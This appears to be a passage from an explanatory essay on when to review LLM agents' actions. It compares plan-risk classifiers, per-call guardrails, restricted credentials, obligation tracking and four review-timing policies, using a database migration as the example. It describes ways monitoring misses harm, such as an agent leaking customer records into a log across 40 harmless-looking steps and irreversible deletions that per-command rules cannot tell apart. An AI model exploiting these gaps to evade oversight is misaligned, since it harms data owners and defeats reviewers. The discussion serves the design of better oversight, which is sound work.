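|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 97% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 31% |

GPT-5 classified 42.5% of plans correctly, barely more than the 40% it would have got right by flagging every plan. Safiron did far better, but it was trained on the same four kinds of inserted risk that appear in the test, while the general models had to infer what the researchers counted as risky. Safiron named the right type of risk in only 65% of the risky plans it caught. If 1 plan in 100 were risky, only 13% of the plans it flagged would be risky.

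*StepGuard* (2026) contrasts Safiron's review of whole plans with guardrails that check one tool call at a time. Some of these guardrails use fixed rules. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes a simulated airline where the original tool for cancelling a ticket requires only the ticket number. The guarded version also takes the customer's identity and checks that the ticket belongs to that customer. This check is as reliable at step 1 as at step 100, because it uses no information about the rest of the run.

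Fixed rules cover only the situations their writers anticipated. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026) instead asks an LLM whether each proposed action is allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. This covers more situations but brings back the risk of misjudgement.

If an agent's permissions are limited, nobody has to judge each action it attempts. But the agent may get stuck. In the migration, the read-only credential lowers the chance of success from 0.76 to 0.64. If a failed run costs 500 dollars to repeat, this restriction costs 60 dollars on average. It is worthwhile if write access would add even a 0.1% chance of a 100,000-dollar loss, which is 100 dollars on average.

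Rules about single actions can also miss things the agent should have done but didn't. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) calls these omissions unfulfilled obligations and describes ObligationGuard, a model trained to find them in recorded runs. In the migration, every use of a temporary write credential might be legitimate, but the agent could finish without revoking it. At step 4, a reviewer could record that the agent is obliged to revoke the credential when the work is done and to test the backup before deleting anything.

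### Four ways to time a review

The policies below differ in when a person or model reviews the run and what information is available by then. The table applies each one to step 4 of the migration.

| Policy | Does it deal with the bad backup? | Does it deal with the write credential? |
|---|---|---|
| Review the plan | Only if the plan describes how the agent will copy the files | Only if the plan names the credential |
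| Review before irreversible steps | Yes, if the review includes a test restore | Only if the review covers every dangerous use |
| Re-score early steps as evidence arrives | Only if something tests the backup | Perhaps, once the agent starts using it improperly |
| Postpone commitments | Yes, if the old tables survive until someone has tested the backup | Yes, if the agent gets write access only when needed |

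Reviewing the plan is most useful when the mistake is in the plan. The migration agent deletes the old tables at step 60 but doesn't test the new server until step 95. A reviewer could move the deletion after the tests without forecasting anything. Kumar and colleagues describe a document-editing task in which the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan assumed the wrong formatting. The result would have scored 0.29, while the same agent scored 0.99 when it had the right content. Nothing in the agent's behaviour distinguished the two runs, so only checking the plan's content could have caught the error.

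However, a sound plan can still omit the dangerous detail. "Back up the database" could mean either copying the live database or exporting it properly. The agent may also change its plan after an error message, so the approval then covers a plan it is no longer following.

Reviews before irreversible steps focus people's attention where a mistake would do the most harm. In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, so reviewing only those would mean fewer than one pause per 100 calls on average. Reviewing every call would mean 100 pauses and could cause approval fatigue. Fatigue lowers $e$ in the cost formula, so each unnecessary request can reduce the value of the necessary ones. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) limits requests by first letting the agent correct a rejected tool call. If the agent runs out of retries, the system blocks the call and sends a person the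 full history.

It can be hard to tell which step is irreversible. Suppose the company has three copies of a table. Only the third deletion destroys the data, because a copy remains after each of the first two. A rule applied to each command separately treats all three deletions alike, so it either flags them all for review or fails to flag the third.

Harm can also build up through many steps that each look harmless. An agent might write a few customer records into an ordinary log file at each of 40 steps, until the log holds most of the database. No single step would trigger a review. Of the four policies, re-scoring the whole run as it grows handles this best, because the evaluator can consider the steps together. It also suits early exploration, whose purpose may become clear only later.

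Re-scoring helps only if evidence arrives in time. The bad backup at step 4 produces no further evidence until someone tries to restore it, so an evaluator who rereads the transcript before then will learn nothing new about it. Judging every step so far after each step of a 100-step run also takes 5,050 judgements, and any of them could raise a false alarm. It makes more sense to reconsider an early action when something relevant happens, such as an error that mentions the backup file.

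Postponing commitments removes much of the need to judge them early. The agent could rename the old tables instead of deleting them, and the company could keep them for two weeks after the tests pass. If the new server turned out to be missing data, someone could restore the names in seconds. This works best when keeping options open takes few resources, as storing old data usually does.

An early action becomes harder to undo when circumstances keep changing after it. If customers place orders on a new server for two weeks, going back to the old database tables would lose those orders. Some decisions, such as the choice of database software, can't be postponed because later steps depend on them. Postponing the others can leave a reviewer with 20 decisions to approve at once, just when everyone wants the job finished.

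*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) holds back only the agent's final reply until a model has checked the run. This can keep harmful text from reaching the user, but it doesn't delay the agent's commands, which have already taken effect by then. In the migration, the old tables would already be gone when the reply was held for approval.
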